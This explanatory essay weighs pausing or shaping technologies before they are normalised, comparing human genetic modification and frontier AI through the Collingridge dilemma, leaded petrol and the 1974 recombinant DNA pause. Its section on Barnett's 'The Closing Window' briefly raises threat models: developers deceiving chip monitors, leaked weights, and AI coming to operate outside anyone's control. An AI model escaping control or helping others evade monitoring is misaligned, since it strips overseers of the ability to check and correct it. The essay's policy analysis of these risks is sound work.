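# Pausing or Shaping a Technology on Ethical Grounds Before It Is Normalised: Human Genetic Modification and AI

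## What does it mean to pause or shape a technology before it is normalised?

Pausing or shaping a technology before it is normalised means deciding whether to develop it, and on what terms, before many people depend on it. Normalisation is the process by which a contested practice becomes legal, routine and paid for, and no longer needs defending. A society can still change its mind afterwards, but it then has to overcome professional habits and resistance from companies and people who have planned their lives around the practice.

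People have long made such decisions about human genetic modification. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in 1974, a year before the Asilomar conference in California set terms for resuming them, and people have argued ever since about which changes to human DNA to permit. The question became prominent in artificial intelligence in 2023, when people publicly called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and in 2026 some developers temporarily halted parts of their own work.

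### Three kinds of genetic intervention

Somatic editing changes genes in a patient's body cells, and the changes should not pass to the patient's children. Like ordinary medicine, it is meant to treat only the person who is ill. In a 2022 trial, doctors used base editing, which alters a single letter of DNA, on immune cells for a British teenager with leukaemia after every other option had failed. Hunt reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that ten more people have since had the treatment. In 2025, doctors used base editing on a baby with a rare and dangerous genetic disease. Patients like these can still pass on their original mutations.

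Heritable editing changes genes in eggs, sperm or embryos that are then used for a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and he went to prison for it. Editing an embryo in a laboratory, studying it for a few days and discarding it is not heritable editing, because no descendants can inherit the change.

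Embryo selection lets parents choose among embryos without changing their DNA. A clinic fertilises several eggs by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), tests the embryos and transfers one with the result the parents want. Parents can choose only from the embryos they produce, and sometimes too few are suitable. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) follows a New York couple, Nicole and Asaf Ezra. Nicole carries a mutation that causes growths in the digestive system, which can turn cancerous. After rounds of IVF, they obtained one embryo without the mutation, but they lost the pregnancy. They have since donated embryos to Origin Genomics, a start-up that tests editing tools on stem cells taken from such embryos, and invested in the company.

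### How developers make a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) gives a similar definition. A model that counts as frontier AI one year may therefore be ordinary the next.

A model of this kind is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train its abilities rather than writing them in by hand. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model with broad knowledge but no specific task. Further training, called post-training, then fits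 the model to specific tasks, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results.

Release comes last. A company can keep the model for its own staff, let customers use it through a website or software connection that the company controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it, although cheaper methods of copying a strong model's abilities into a smaller one are spreading.

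### A capability is not its uses

The capability to edit embryos has different uses, such as starting a pregnancy or studying how embryos develop. Kathy Niakan's team at Cambridge, whose work Hunt reports, edited donated embryos to learn what a gene called NANOG does in the first days of development, with no plan to start a pregnancy. Laurie Zoloth, a scholar of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, thinks embryo editing should stay banned for now on safety grounds alone, except for research.

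National laws also distinguish between using a genetically modified embryo to start a pregnancy and studying one in the laboratory, though not uniformly. According to *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of policy in 96 countries, 75 prohibit the reproductive use (five of them with exceptions) and none explicitly permits it. For laboratory research, 23 countries prohibit it, 11 explicitly permit it, and most have no specific policy. The researchers and ethicists who called for a moratorium in 2019 also excluded laboratory and somatic research from it, according to The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*.

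People who object to editing human embryos have to specify which use they object to. The worry that an edit might injure a child, and that child's children, does not apply to an embryo that is never implanted. Someone who believes that embryos have the moral standing of persons would consider the laboratory work wrong whether or not anyone is born from it, but might be less troubled by a safe edit that saved an embryo from disease.

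With AI the two are harder to separate, because a general-purpose model has many uses. A system that can write working software can also help to write malware. The natural remedy for malware is to pursue the people who make and spread it, and to leave everyone else's access alone. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) accept that restricting a capability may prevent more good uses than bad ones. They would still restrict it where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be targeted. These conditions matter in their example of a model that designs new toxins. Such a model is dangerous only in combination with the means to make and distribute the toxins, so controlling the chemicals may reduce the need to control the model.

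However, some objections to AI concern the capability itself. A rule about what customers may do with a system does not address the fear that it might come to operate outside anyone's control, since that could happen even if no customer intended harm.

Research on edited embryos is logically distinct from making edited babies, but in practice the first can help lead to the second. Origin's chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes that laboratory results will persuade Congress to lift its ban on the US drug regulator considering trials with edited embryos. A person who objects only to edited babies therefore has some reason to watch the research, but this is not enough reason to stop it.

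### From ban to unrestricted development

Between forbidding a technology and leaving it alone lie several other responses, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

1. A ban is a prohibition with no planned end, such as a law against starting any pregnancy with an edited embryo.
2. A pause, or moratorium, is an agreed or imposed stop on defined work, for a set time or until a condition is met. Three gene-therapy bodies asked for one in 2025, as described by Foong (2025), in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*.
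3. Conditional permission lets work begin once named requirements are in place. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) lists the oversight that a country would need before any clinical use.
4. Shaping lets a technology go ahead while changing its design, uses, order of development or conditions of release. OpenAI did this when it removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2.
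5. Unrestricted development leaves the choice to makers and users. Stability AI came near it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose early versions had a safety filter that users could disable by deleting a few lines of code.

Labels such as "ban" and "moratorium" are a poor guide to what a policy does. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* uses "ban" in its headline and "moratorium" in its text. Center for Genetics and Society's *China bans clinical research in germline genome editing as ‘irresponsible’* concerns a Chinese guideline against clinical research on heritable editing. According to the account that opens the piece, the guideline also sets conditions for reconsidering the ban: settled questions of safety and efficacy, broad social consensus, and rigorous evaluation.

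Asking what would end a restriction helps distinguish a pause from a ban. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), gene-therapy bodies said heritable editing should remain off limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical case and safety data spanning several generations. They added that ethical concerns would remain even with long-term data from primates. A pause works as a ban if nobody expects its conditions to be met, so people who would accept a pause but not a ban are entitled to ask which one is being proposed.

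Some proposals don't fit neatly into any of the five. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the capacity to govern it. This plan would change little for developers at first, but it would protect governments' ability to choose later.

### The parts of normalisation

Normalisation has at least four parts: legal permission, routine professional use, commercial supply and moral acceptance. They often happen at different times, and one can happen without the others, though in hindsight they look like a single event.

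Somatic editing is normalised. Regulators approve treatments, hospitals give them, companies develop them for sale, and the bodies that most firmly oppose heritable editing present somatic editing as legitimate. Some methods are still in trials and few people have had them, but a doctor who proposes to edit a patient's blood cells no longer has to defend editing itself, only the safety and benefit of that treatment, as she would for any new drug.

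Heritable editing is not normalised. No country in the 2020 survey explicitly permits it, no profession practises it, and ISCT and its partners call it "ethically indefensible". Yet companies and investors have begun to organise commercial supply before the other three parts of normalisation are in place. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names three start-ups that, according to 2025 reports, hoped to develop embryo editing and perhaps use it in pregnancies. It also describes a meeting in Berkeley, California, held partly to bring investors and companies together. The gene-therapy bodies had this sort of activity in mind when they warned of "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice. Such investment does not itself change the law, but it gives more people a stake in changing it.

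Even critics of gene editing recommend embryo selection as an alternative when it is used to avoid serious inherited disease. But NPR reports that companies also screen embryos for IQ and height, selling this service while people still debate whether anyone should offer it.

AI is normalised in some respects and not in others. Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people use general-purpose systems for work and learning, so routine use and commercial supply are hard to dispute, whatever one thinks about the morality or the law. But a model more capable than today's has no users yet, and in that sense nothing about it is normal. The chips, staff and revenue behind today's products also help train the next model, so acceptance of the products can support further development without anyone having argued for that development.

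### Why genetics is the usual comparison

Genetic modification is a civilian technology that scientists themselves proposed to hold back while sick people were waiting for its benefits. Most histories of restraint lack such a case, and the better-known examples come largely from weapons. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists dozens of technologies that someone delayed or dropped, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the nuclear weapons programmes that states ever considered. Governments ran most of those projects and could cancel them. Frontier AI is developed largely by companies with customers, so genetic medicine is a closer comparison.

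In human genetic modification, somatic editing became acceptable while the prohibition on heritable editing stayed in place, so we can't simply conclude from its history that restraint works or that resistance always fades. The comparison with AI is limited because a heritable edit has to pass through a clinic and a pregnancy before it affects anyone, whereas a company can use one trained model for thousands of purposes, and others can copy it once the weights are public.

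### Whether restraint is right, whether it is possible, and who may decide

Disputes over pausing a technology tend to conflate three questions. The moral question is whether pausing would be right, given what the technology might do and what people would lose by waiting. The practical question is whether anyone could enforce a pause. The question of authority is who may decide, and at what stage.

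Whether a technology can be stopped is a separate question from whether it should be, but people often answer the second by saying "someone will build it anyway", which addresses only the first. A Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation treats governing how people use AI as workable, but says no single jurisdiction can limit the development of more capable systems, because the knowledge is public and the computing power is for sale. If that is correct, one country's rules would not be enough, but the development could still be a bad idea. People make the reverse mistake when they assume that a strong case against edited babies means prohibition will prevent them. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", with parents travelling to wherever the rules are looser.

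Maas separates the moral question from the practical one, and argues that people are too pessimistic about the practical one because abandoned technologies are so easily forgotten. He does not claim that restraint on AI would be easy. The two questions overlap when a careful developer's pause would merely let a careless one take the lead. The pause's futility is then also a moral reason against it, at least for someone who judges the pause by its results. This objection depends on the conditions of the particular pause, and might not apply to a coordinated one.

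Authority gets the least attention of the three. He Jiankui in effect decided for everyone in 2018. Tie plans to go through Congress and regulators abroad. The Ezras have a claim to be heard because they have more at stake than most legislators, but the children concerned cannot be consulted. In AI, the company that trains the model often makes the equivalent decision, and people disagree about the stage at which others may intervene. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a debate over whether to regulate models or their uses, and propose regulating the large developers instead. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* objects that the first wave of AI policy concentrates on checks between training and wide release. By then the capability exists, and a developer can use it internally without releasing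 it.

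## Why is it hard to choose the right moment to act?

A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is far harder to change. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

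To avoid a harm, people have to know that a technology causes it and be able to change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs Collingridge's argument for the dilemma from these two conditions. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but he thought nobody could have foreseen the polluted air or the lead in the petrol. Decades later the effects were obvious but hard to do much about.

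Anyone who proposes pausing a technology early has little evidence to support the pause, but waiting means facing companies and customers who would lose by it.

### How leaded petrol became hard to remove

Entrenchment is the growth of investment, habits, interests and dependence that makes a technology hard to change. Collingridge attributed it to interdependence. As other technologies adapt to a new one, changing it means changing them too. Lead in petrol, one of the harms in his car example, shows this process in detail. Needleman and Gee tell its history in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, using letters, conference records and court rulings. The lead industry attacked Needleman, among other scientists, so he is not a neutral historian.

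Early car engines "knocked" when the petrol ignited too soon. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, carmakers could keep engine compression low and waste fuel, build smaller, more efficient engines that ran on better fuel, or add something to the petrol. Thomas Midgley, the chief chemist at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking.

Sunk investment soon affected what General Motors said about alternatives to lead. In 1921 Midgley drove a car fuelled by petrol blended with 30 per cent alcohol to a meeting of engineers, where he praised alcohol as a fuel. In 1924 General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil formed the Ethyl Corporation to make the lead additive. By April 1925, with money going into the plants, Midgley and his superior Charles Kettering were claiming that no other known material would prevent engine knock.

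Other industries then came to depend on the lead additive. By 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained it, and only one major brand did not use it. Ethyl refused to let dealers wholesale its product if they used alcohol in other fuels. A rival alcohol blend called Agrol reached 2,000 service stations, but it cost dealers a penny more to handle, and by 1939 its plant had closed. When Thomas Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to study alcohol fuel in 1974, he did not know that anyone had studied it before.

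With many technologies, users who have learned one way of working resist learning another. Drivers had nothing to learn to use leaded petrol, so the experts' habits mattered more. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory the lead companies funded, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers. He concluded that such levels were natural and therefore harmless. For about forty years the industry paid for all the research on the additive. Genus and Stirling report in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that the domination of a field by a few experts became known as the "Kehoe problem".

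Official decisions also set a legal precedent in favour of leaded petrol. In 1926 the US Public Health Service recommended a limit on the lead additive, and Ethyl accepted it immediately, which relieved the pressure on the government to make binding rules. Ten years later the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the ground that it was "entirely safe" for the public. After that, any official who wanted to restrict it had to contradict the government's earlier position.

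By the 1970s the companies were well organised to defend leaded petrol. As the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, an industry advertisement claimed that removing it would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and the first court to hear the case overturned the rules.

### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes developed a related idea, technological momentum. Scholars disagreed about whether technology drives social change or society shapes technology, and Hughes thought the answer depended on the technology's age. People have a good deal of control over a young system. As it grows and institutions form around it, it becomes harder to steer and begins to change the society that made it. For example, American cities that grew up with the car, many of them in the west, are laid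 out differently from older ones in the east.

On this view, people lose control of a technology gradually, not on a particular date. The example of the car also suggests why some mature technologies are easier to remove than others. Getting rid of cars would mean rebuilding cities, whereas refiners could phase out leaded petrol by no longer adding lead to each new batch.

### Early warnings and late control

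Collingridge called late control of a technology "costly and slow". He did not go quite as far as a strict reading of the dilemma, in which early ignorance is total and late change is impossible. The history of leaded petrol counts against both parts of that reading.

Some people foresaw the harm from leaded petrol. In 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. By 1925 about a dozen workers who made the lead additive had died, and many others had become mentally ill. At a conference in Washington that May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. Henderson was describing the power half of the dilemma that Collingridge set out in 1980, which is that a technology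 is hard to control once it is widely used.

Ethyl then suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The pause had a condition for ending it, and the committee had only seven months. It studied 252 drivers, garage and filling-station attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to pay for long-term studies. The companies got permission to resume sales, but the Public Health Service never carried out the studies.

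Henderson turned out to be right, but this does not prove that officials could have known it in 1925. Other public-health experts at the conference sided with the industry, and people tend to forget warnings that turn out to be wrong. However, one of those experts, Emery Hayhurst, was a paid consultant to Ethyl, and a week before the conference he had written privately that he agreed with the worries about lead but that progress could not go on under such restrictions. Officials also had some evidence to go on, since doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison.

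The dilemma also assumes that knowledge arrives with time. In this case little did, because nobody independent was studying the harm. Fifty-four years after Henderson's warning, McEvoy (1979) still found the evidence of harm from everyday exposure inconclusive, and in most cases barely circumstantial, in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised. In the same year Needleman published a study that linked higher lead levels in children's milk teeth to lower IQ, and the industry disputed that too.

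Controlling leaded petrol late still worked. In 1970 General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol but had since sold its stake in Ethyl, announced that it would fit catalytic converters to meet new clean-air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the company now needed unleaded petrol. An appeal court restored the EPA's rules in 1976. Over the next four years the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead level fell by 37 per cent. By 2012 nearly every country had phased out leaded petrol.

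Change was therefore still possible after leaded petrol became entrenched, but the delay did great harm. The damage lead does to a child's brain is mostly permanent, and the metal is still in soils and sediments. The phase-out also depended partly on luck, because catalytic converters happened not to work with leaded petrol. If they had, the EPA would have had to win on health evidence alone, perhaps with General Motors still opposed.

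### Collingridge's remedy: keep decisions cheap to correct

People who cite the dilemma often leave out Collingridge's proposed response, which was to choose technologies and policies that are easy to correct. He meant that people can discover and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that it does little damage in the meantime. He did not think better forecasting would help, because early on nobody knows enough even to assign sensible probabilities to the outcomes.

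Collingridge wanted to keep several technical options available so that nobody depends on just one. He favoured short lead times, low fixed costs, little specialised infrastructure, and many small units rather than a few large ones. He studied nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, where building on a large scale was expected to save money but made a wrong decision slow and expensive to reverse. He also wanted public scrutiny to continue after a technology was established.

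American officials could have applied this approach to petrol in 1925 by protecting the sale of alcohol blends alongside leaded fuel and paying for independent monitoring. They could have taken both steps without predicting what lead would do to children's IQ.

Flexibility takes resources, however, and Croy argues that Collingridge gives no way of deciding how much to spend on it. A developer cannot spend everything on detecting and correcting errors. To choose a sensible amount, she needs to predict roughly how frequent and how bad the errors will be, and Collingridge ruled out that sort of prediction. McEvoy met the same difficulty with lead. He could calculate each policy's cost per unit reduction in blood lead, and he compared a cheap policy to an insurance premium, but he left the policymaker to decide whether the premium was worth paying.

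Croy's objection succeeds against the claim that we can predict nothing, but Collingridge's advice does not depend on that claim. Croy himself thinks foresight comes by degrees, since people could forecast the effects of an electric car in 1990 far better than those of a car in 1908. Genus and Stirling suggest that the knowledge needed to avoid big mistakes may come from similar decisions in the past, even when little is known about the new technology itself. An official in 1925 could have known that lead accumulates in the body and that a fuel in universal use would be hard to withdraw, without being able to estimate the harm from car exhausts.

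By this standard, heritable editing is poorly suited to trial and error. An edit might cause harm that takes decades to appear, and by then the person may have passed the edit on to their children. A clinic can stop editing embryos at any time, but this would not help people already born with edits.

The remedy is less attractive when waiting is dangerous. Croy mentions the search for an AIDS treatment as a case where a less flexible approach may be reasonable, and Genus and Stirling admit that small steps are hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which call for large changes quickly. People who want to go ahead with a technology can fairly argue that waiting is also dangerous for patients with no other treatment.

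### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also aims to keep options open. He asks whether major governments could still halt AI development if they came to believe that further frontier development was too dangerous, though he does not recommend a halt today.

He wants states to remain able to prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that would help developers get round that limit. Each state would also be able to check that the others were complying. People could go on using existing models.

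The scheme concentrates on training because training a model is easier to detect than running one. Barnett says that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch a vast number of small clusters.

Barnett describes fifteen developments that could take this capacity away, in four groups:

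- **Hardware.** Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips too widely for governments to find them, or developers could learn to deceive the monitors.
- **Training methods.** Developers could spread one training run across many small clusters, or find methods that need much less computing.
- **Dangerous models.** Someone could train a model capable of catastrophe, or of helping to build one, and its weights could leak.
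- **Politics.** Society could come to depend on AI, companies could lobby against restraint, or rival states could refuse inspections.

He rates five of the fifteen as almost impossible to reverse, and all five are about better methods or dangerous models. He rates society's dependence on AI as only difficult to reverse, and company influence as reversible. Those two obstacles did the most to protect leaded petrol, but they are not the ones that worry him most. Leaded petrol disappeared from sale when refiners stopped making it, but a published model keeps working without a manufacturer. Even an unpublished model is a problem, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and no one knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

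It is well established that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, so governments could still track it. How fast AI training becomes more efficient is far less certain. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 10,000 chips to train now. After two years, a training run of the same length would take about 1,100 chips at the slow rate, which an inspector might well find, but only about three at the fast rate, which an inspector would have little hope of finding.

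Barnett bases his argument on other people's research, presents no new data, and does not explain how he arrived at the reversibility ratings, so they are best read as one informed person's judgement. The ratings also apply to one demanding kind of restraint. A government that relied on legal liability, or on companies reporting their own test results, would need much less of this machinery, though Barnett thinks it would also get less safety.

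Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and he concludes that governments should act early. But this reasoning would support acting now in any year, so it cannot identify the right moment. The case for acting now depends on the steps imposing little burden, as Barnett says they do. He proposes mandatory reporting by AI developers, talks between the United States and China, tracking devices that owners of new chips cannot switch off, and limits on direct sales of chips to small buyers. The reporting and the talks are easy to defend even if his fears are exaggerated. The devices and sales limits restrict buyers who may have done nothing wrong, and justifying them requires better evidence than he gives.

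Barnett's plan also conflicts with Collingridge's preference for many small units. He wants chips to stay in a few large data centres because inspectors can find them more easily there. A government that took his advice would keep more of its power to stop AI development, but it would also favour the large companies that he expects to lobby against restraint.

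## What did the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA achieve, and what did it leave out?

In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The technique was only a few years old and had no practical use yet, so no industry or patients depended on it. The biologists had no evidence that it had harmed anyone. They were in the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is still easy to control but its harms are hard to predict.

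### How one postponed experiment led to a pause

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry new genes into animal cells. His laboratory also planned to join the virus's DNA to bacterial genes and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. When Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop in June 1971, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object.

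The call annoyed Berg, but he consulted other scientists and then postponed the step that involved *E. coli*. One of them, the virologist David Baltimore, recalled thinking that the probability of harm was small but nobody could argue it was zero. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, draws on recollections like his to ask what people who work on AI safety can learn from the episode.

A newly discovered enzyme, EcoRI, soon made this a problem for the whole field. It leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, so any two pieces cut with it can join, whatever species they come from. Making recombinant DNA had required many enzymes and rare skill, but Berg told Grace that with EcoRI it could be a high-school experiment. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described the method at a conference. The participants then voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine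 the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

Meanwhile, other scientists were requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some planned the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, so his own restraint had not prevented others from doing the work.

### Which experiments the Berg letter covered

Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

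1. Making new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, where those strains did not already have it. This included new combinations of resistance to antibiotics that doctors use, unless the combinations already existed in nature.
2. Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid.

For a third kind of work, joining animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or bacterial viruses, they asked only that scientists weigh their plans carefully. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975.

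The letter's signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments. The pause was to last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules spreading. It had no fixed end date, but the planned meeting gave people reason to expect a decision soon. Berg's committee kept the list of paused experiments short, partly so that more scientists would accept it.

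The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody enforced it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, was doing experiments of the first type and pledged to stop. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause "universally observed", and Grace agrees. Her evidence is mostly statements by Berg and Maxine Singer, who both helped organise the 1975 meeting. They were well placed to hear of violations, but they also had an interest in the pause's reputation.

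### The Asilomar conference

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that companies and government agencies also sent representatives. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes a bad-tempered meeting. One working group proposed detailed restrictions on plasmid research. James Watson had signed the letter calling for the pause but now wanted to end it without such restrictions. Another group wanted to handle most virus experiments under existing guidelines for tumour viruses. Its one dissenter, the NIH virologist Andrew Lewis, wanted scientists to wait for safer organisms. A day later the group changed its report to endorse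 using weakened organisms when putting viral or animal DNA into bacteria.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists they could be liable if their work hurt someone. One lawyer suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over the rules. Berg later told Grace that this session changed the outcome, because scientists who had dismissed the risks now accepted that they had to recommend something.

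The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning Sydney Brenner, a British member of the organising committee, proposed a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The scientists overwhelmingly agreed. Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole. One was Stanley Cohen, who had developed the plasmid method with Boyer and protested that he could not support a text whose wording he had not seen. The new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day.

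### Matching containment to risk

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) proposed that the barriers around an experiment should match its estimated risk. They described two kinds of barrier, physical and biological.

Physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, had four levels. For minimal-risk work, scientists had to wear laboratory coats, disinfect contaminated material and keep food out of the room. Low-risk work added limits on who could enter and a ban on sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. Moderate-risk work also required gloves, safety cabinets and air pressure low enough that air flowed into the room. A high-risk laboratory had airlocks, and everyone showered on leaving.

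Biological containment means using bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory, with plasmids or viruses that can grow only in certain hosts, so an organism that got past the physical barriers should die. Moderate-risk and high-risk work required both physical and biological containment.

A scientist who wanted to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria needed a moderate-risk laboratory, and bacteria and plasmids that had been shown to grow poorly outside it. This was because the DNA of warm-blooded animals, especially primates, seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could make people ill. The same experiment with toad DNA required only a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria and plasmids then available, unless the toad made a known toxin or virus. The scientist could also copy a piece of monkey DNA in a low-risk laboratory if she had purified it, knew what it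 did and could judge it non-toxic.

The tumour-virus experiments that Berg's letter had paused could now go ahead in moderate-risk laboratories with weakened bacteria. Scientists still had to defer work with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They were also not to grow more than ten litres of any culture that might make a harmful product.

Berg and colleagues admitted that these levels were informed guesses. They recommended starting with strict standards and changing them as knowledge improved. Collingridge later recommended much the same approach, in which people make decisions they can easily correct.

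### The 1976 guidelines and the Cambridge hearings

The NIH committee then spent more than a year writing detailed guidelines. In July 1975 it overrode a subcommittee's draft in favour of weaker safety measures, and 48 biologists petitioned the NIH in protest. The committee reconsidered, and after public hearings the NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. Scientists had to follow them to keep their NIH funding. The guidelines did not bind companies, but Berg said that companies obeyed them more closely than almost any university, because local people might otherwise have picketed their laboratories.

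That summer the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held its own hearings on recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Singer defended the NIH guidelines there, but the city council banned such research for three months and later extended the ban to six. It also created the Cambridge Experimental Review Board, made up mostly of non-scientists, to oversee the work.

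Cambridge councillors imposed a pause almost as long as the one scientists had imposed on themselves. Some scientists had feared that public involvement would lead to rigid and permanent restrictions, but in Cambridge it led to a temporary ban and a review board. Cambridge is a single university city, but its example shows that people outside the field could take part in such a decision without stopping the research for good.

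Members of Congress also proposed laws to control recombinant DNA. Singer and other prominent researchers testified against them, and none passed. Berg thought people lost interest in a ban once they saw the technique could become a business.

### Why scientists relaxed the rules

Most of the experiments used K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, dismissed the idea that K-12 could become a dangerous gut bacterium. One of the Asilomar working groups had made similar calculations, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for anyone to consider them properly. The rules did not loosen substantially until the end of 1978.

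Scientists also made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without a serious accident. They learned that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time, so the laboratory experiments were less unusual than they had seemed. By the mid-1990s most recombinant DNA experiments in the United States were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them. The NIH committee continued, but it came to deal mainly with the introduction of recombinant DNA into patients.

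The case for relaxing the rules was good but incomplete. Grace cites the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who found that the few risk experiments the NIH sponsored left some central questions unanswered.

### Was it a success for scientific self-government?

In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg presented Asilomar as a success. He pointed out that scientists, not politicians, religious groups or journalists, had raised the alarm. Elsewhere he wrote that the scientists' openness had won the public's trust.

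Much of the evidence supports him. Boyer and Cohen, who had the most to gain from the new method, signed the letter. The pause ended when its organisers had said it should, and laboratory safety improved. Many biochemists new to the field had been sucking up cultures by mouth and pouring bacteria down the sink, which horrified colleagues with experience of dangerous microbes. The guidelines made the newcomers learn safer methods, which were useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

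Scientists governed themselves only partly by choice. Many at Asilomar wanted to avoid government regulation, and afterwards the NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules. The pause is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no funding conditions or penalties enforced it.

Berg also noticed that scientists readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that if he had needed the new techniques, he would probably have found a reason not to worry. This bias is a reason not to leave safety to each laboratory, though other scientists may correct some of it, as Berg's colleagues did with his.

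### Did they overreact?

Watson came to think the whole attempt at self-regulation had been a mistake. He said he had spent a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science. Cohen compared the Asilomar conference to a witch hunt and said people there were afraid to disagree. David Hogness, who had also signed the letter, warned in 1977 that a costly bureaucracy would delay useful products such as insulin made by bacteria. Even Berg was reluctant to answer when asked whether he regretted speaking out, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

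None of the harms that worried the scientists is known to have occurred. This does not prove Berg's committee wrong, because it had not predicted that they would. Berg told Grace that the committee's members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that none of them could say the risk was zero.

An unlikely disaster can be worth guarding against. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100,000 people, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save 50 lives on average, which would justify a fairly long delay. But nobody in 1974 could estimate any of these figures, and the same reasoning could justify delaying almost anything if the imagined catastrophe is large enough.

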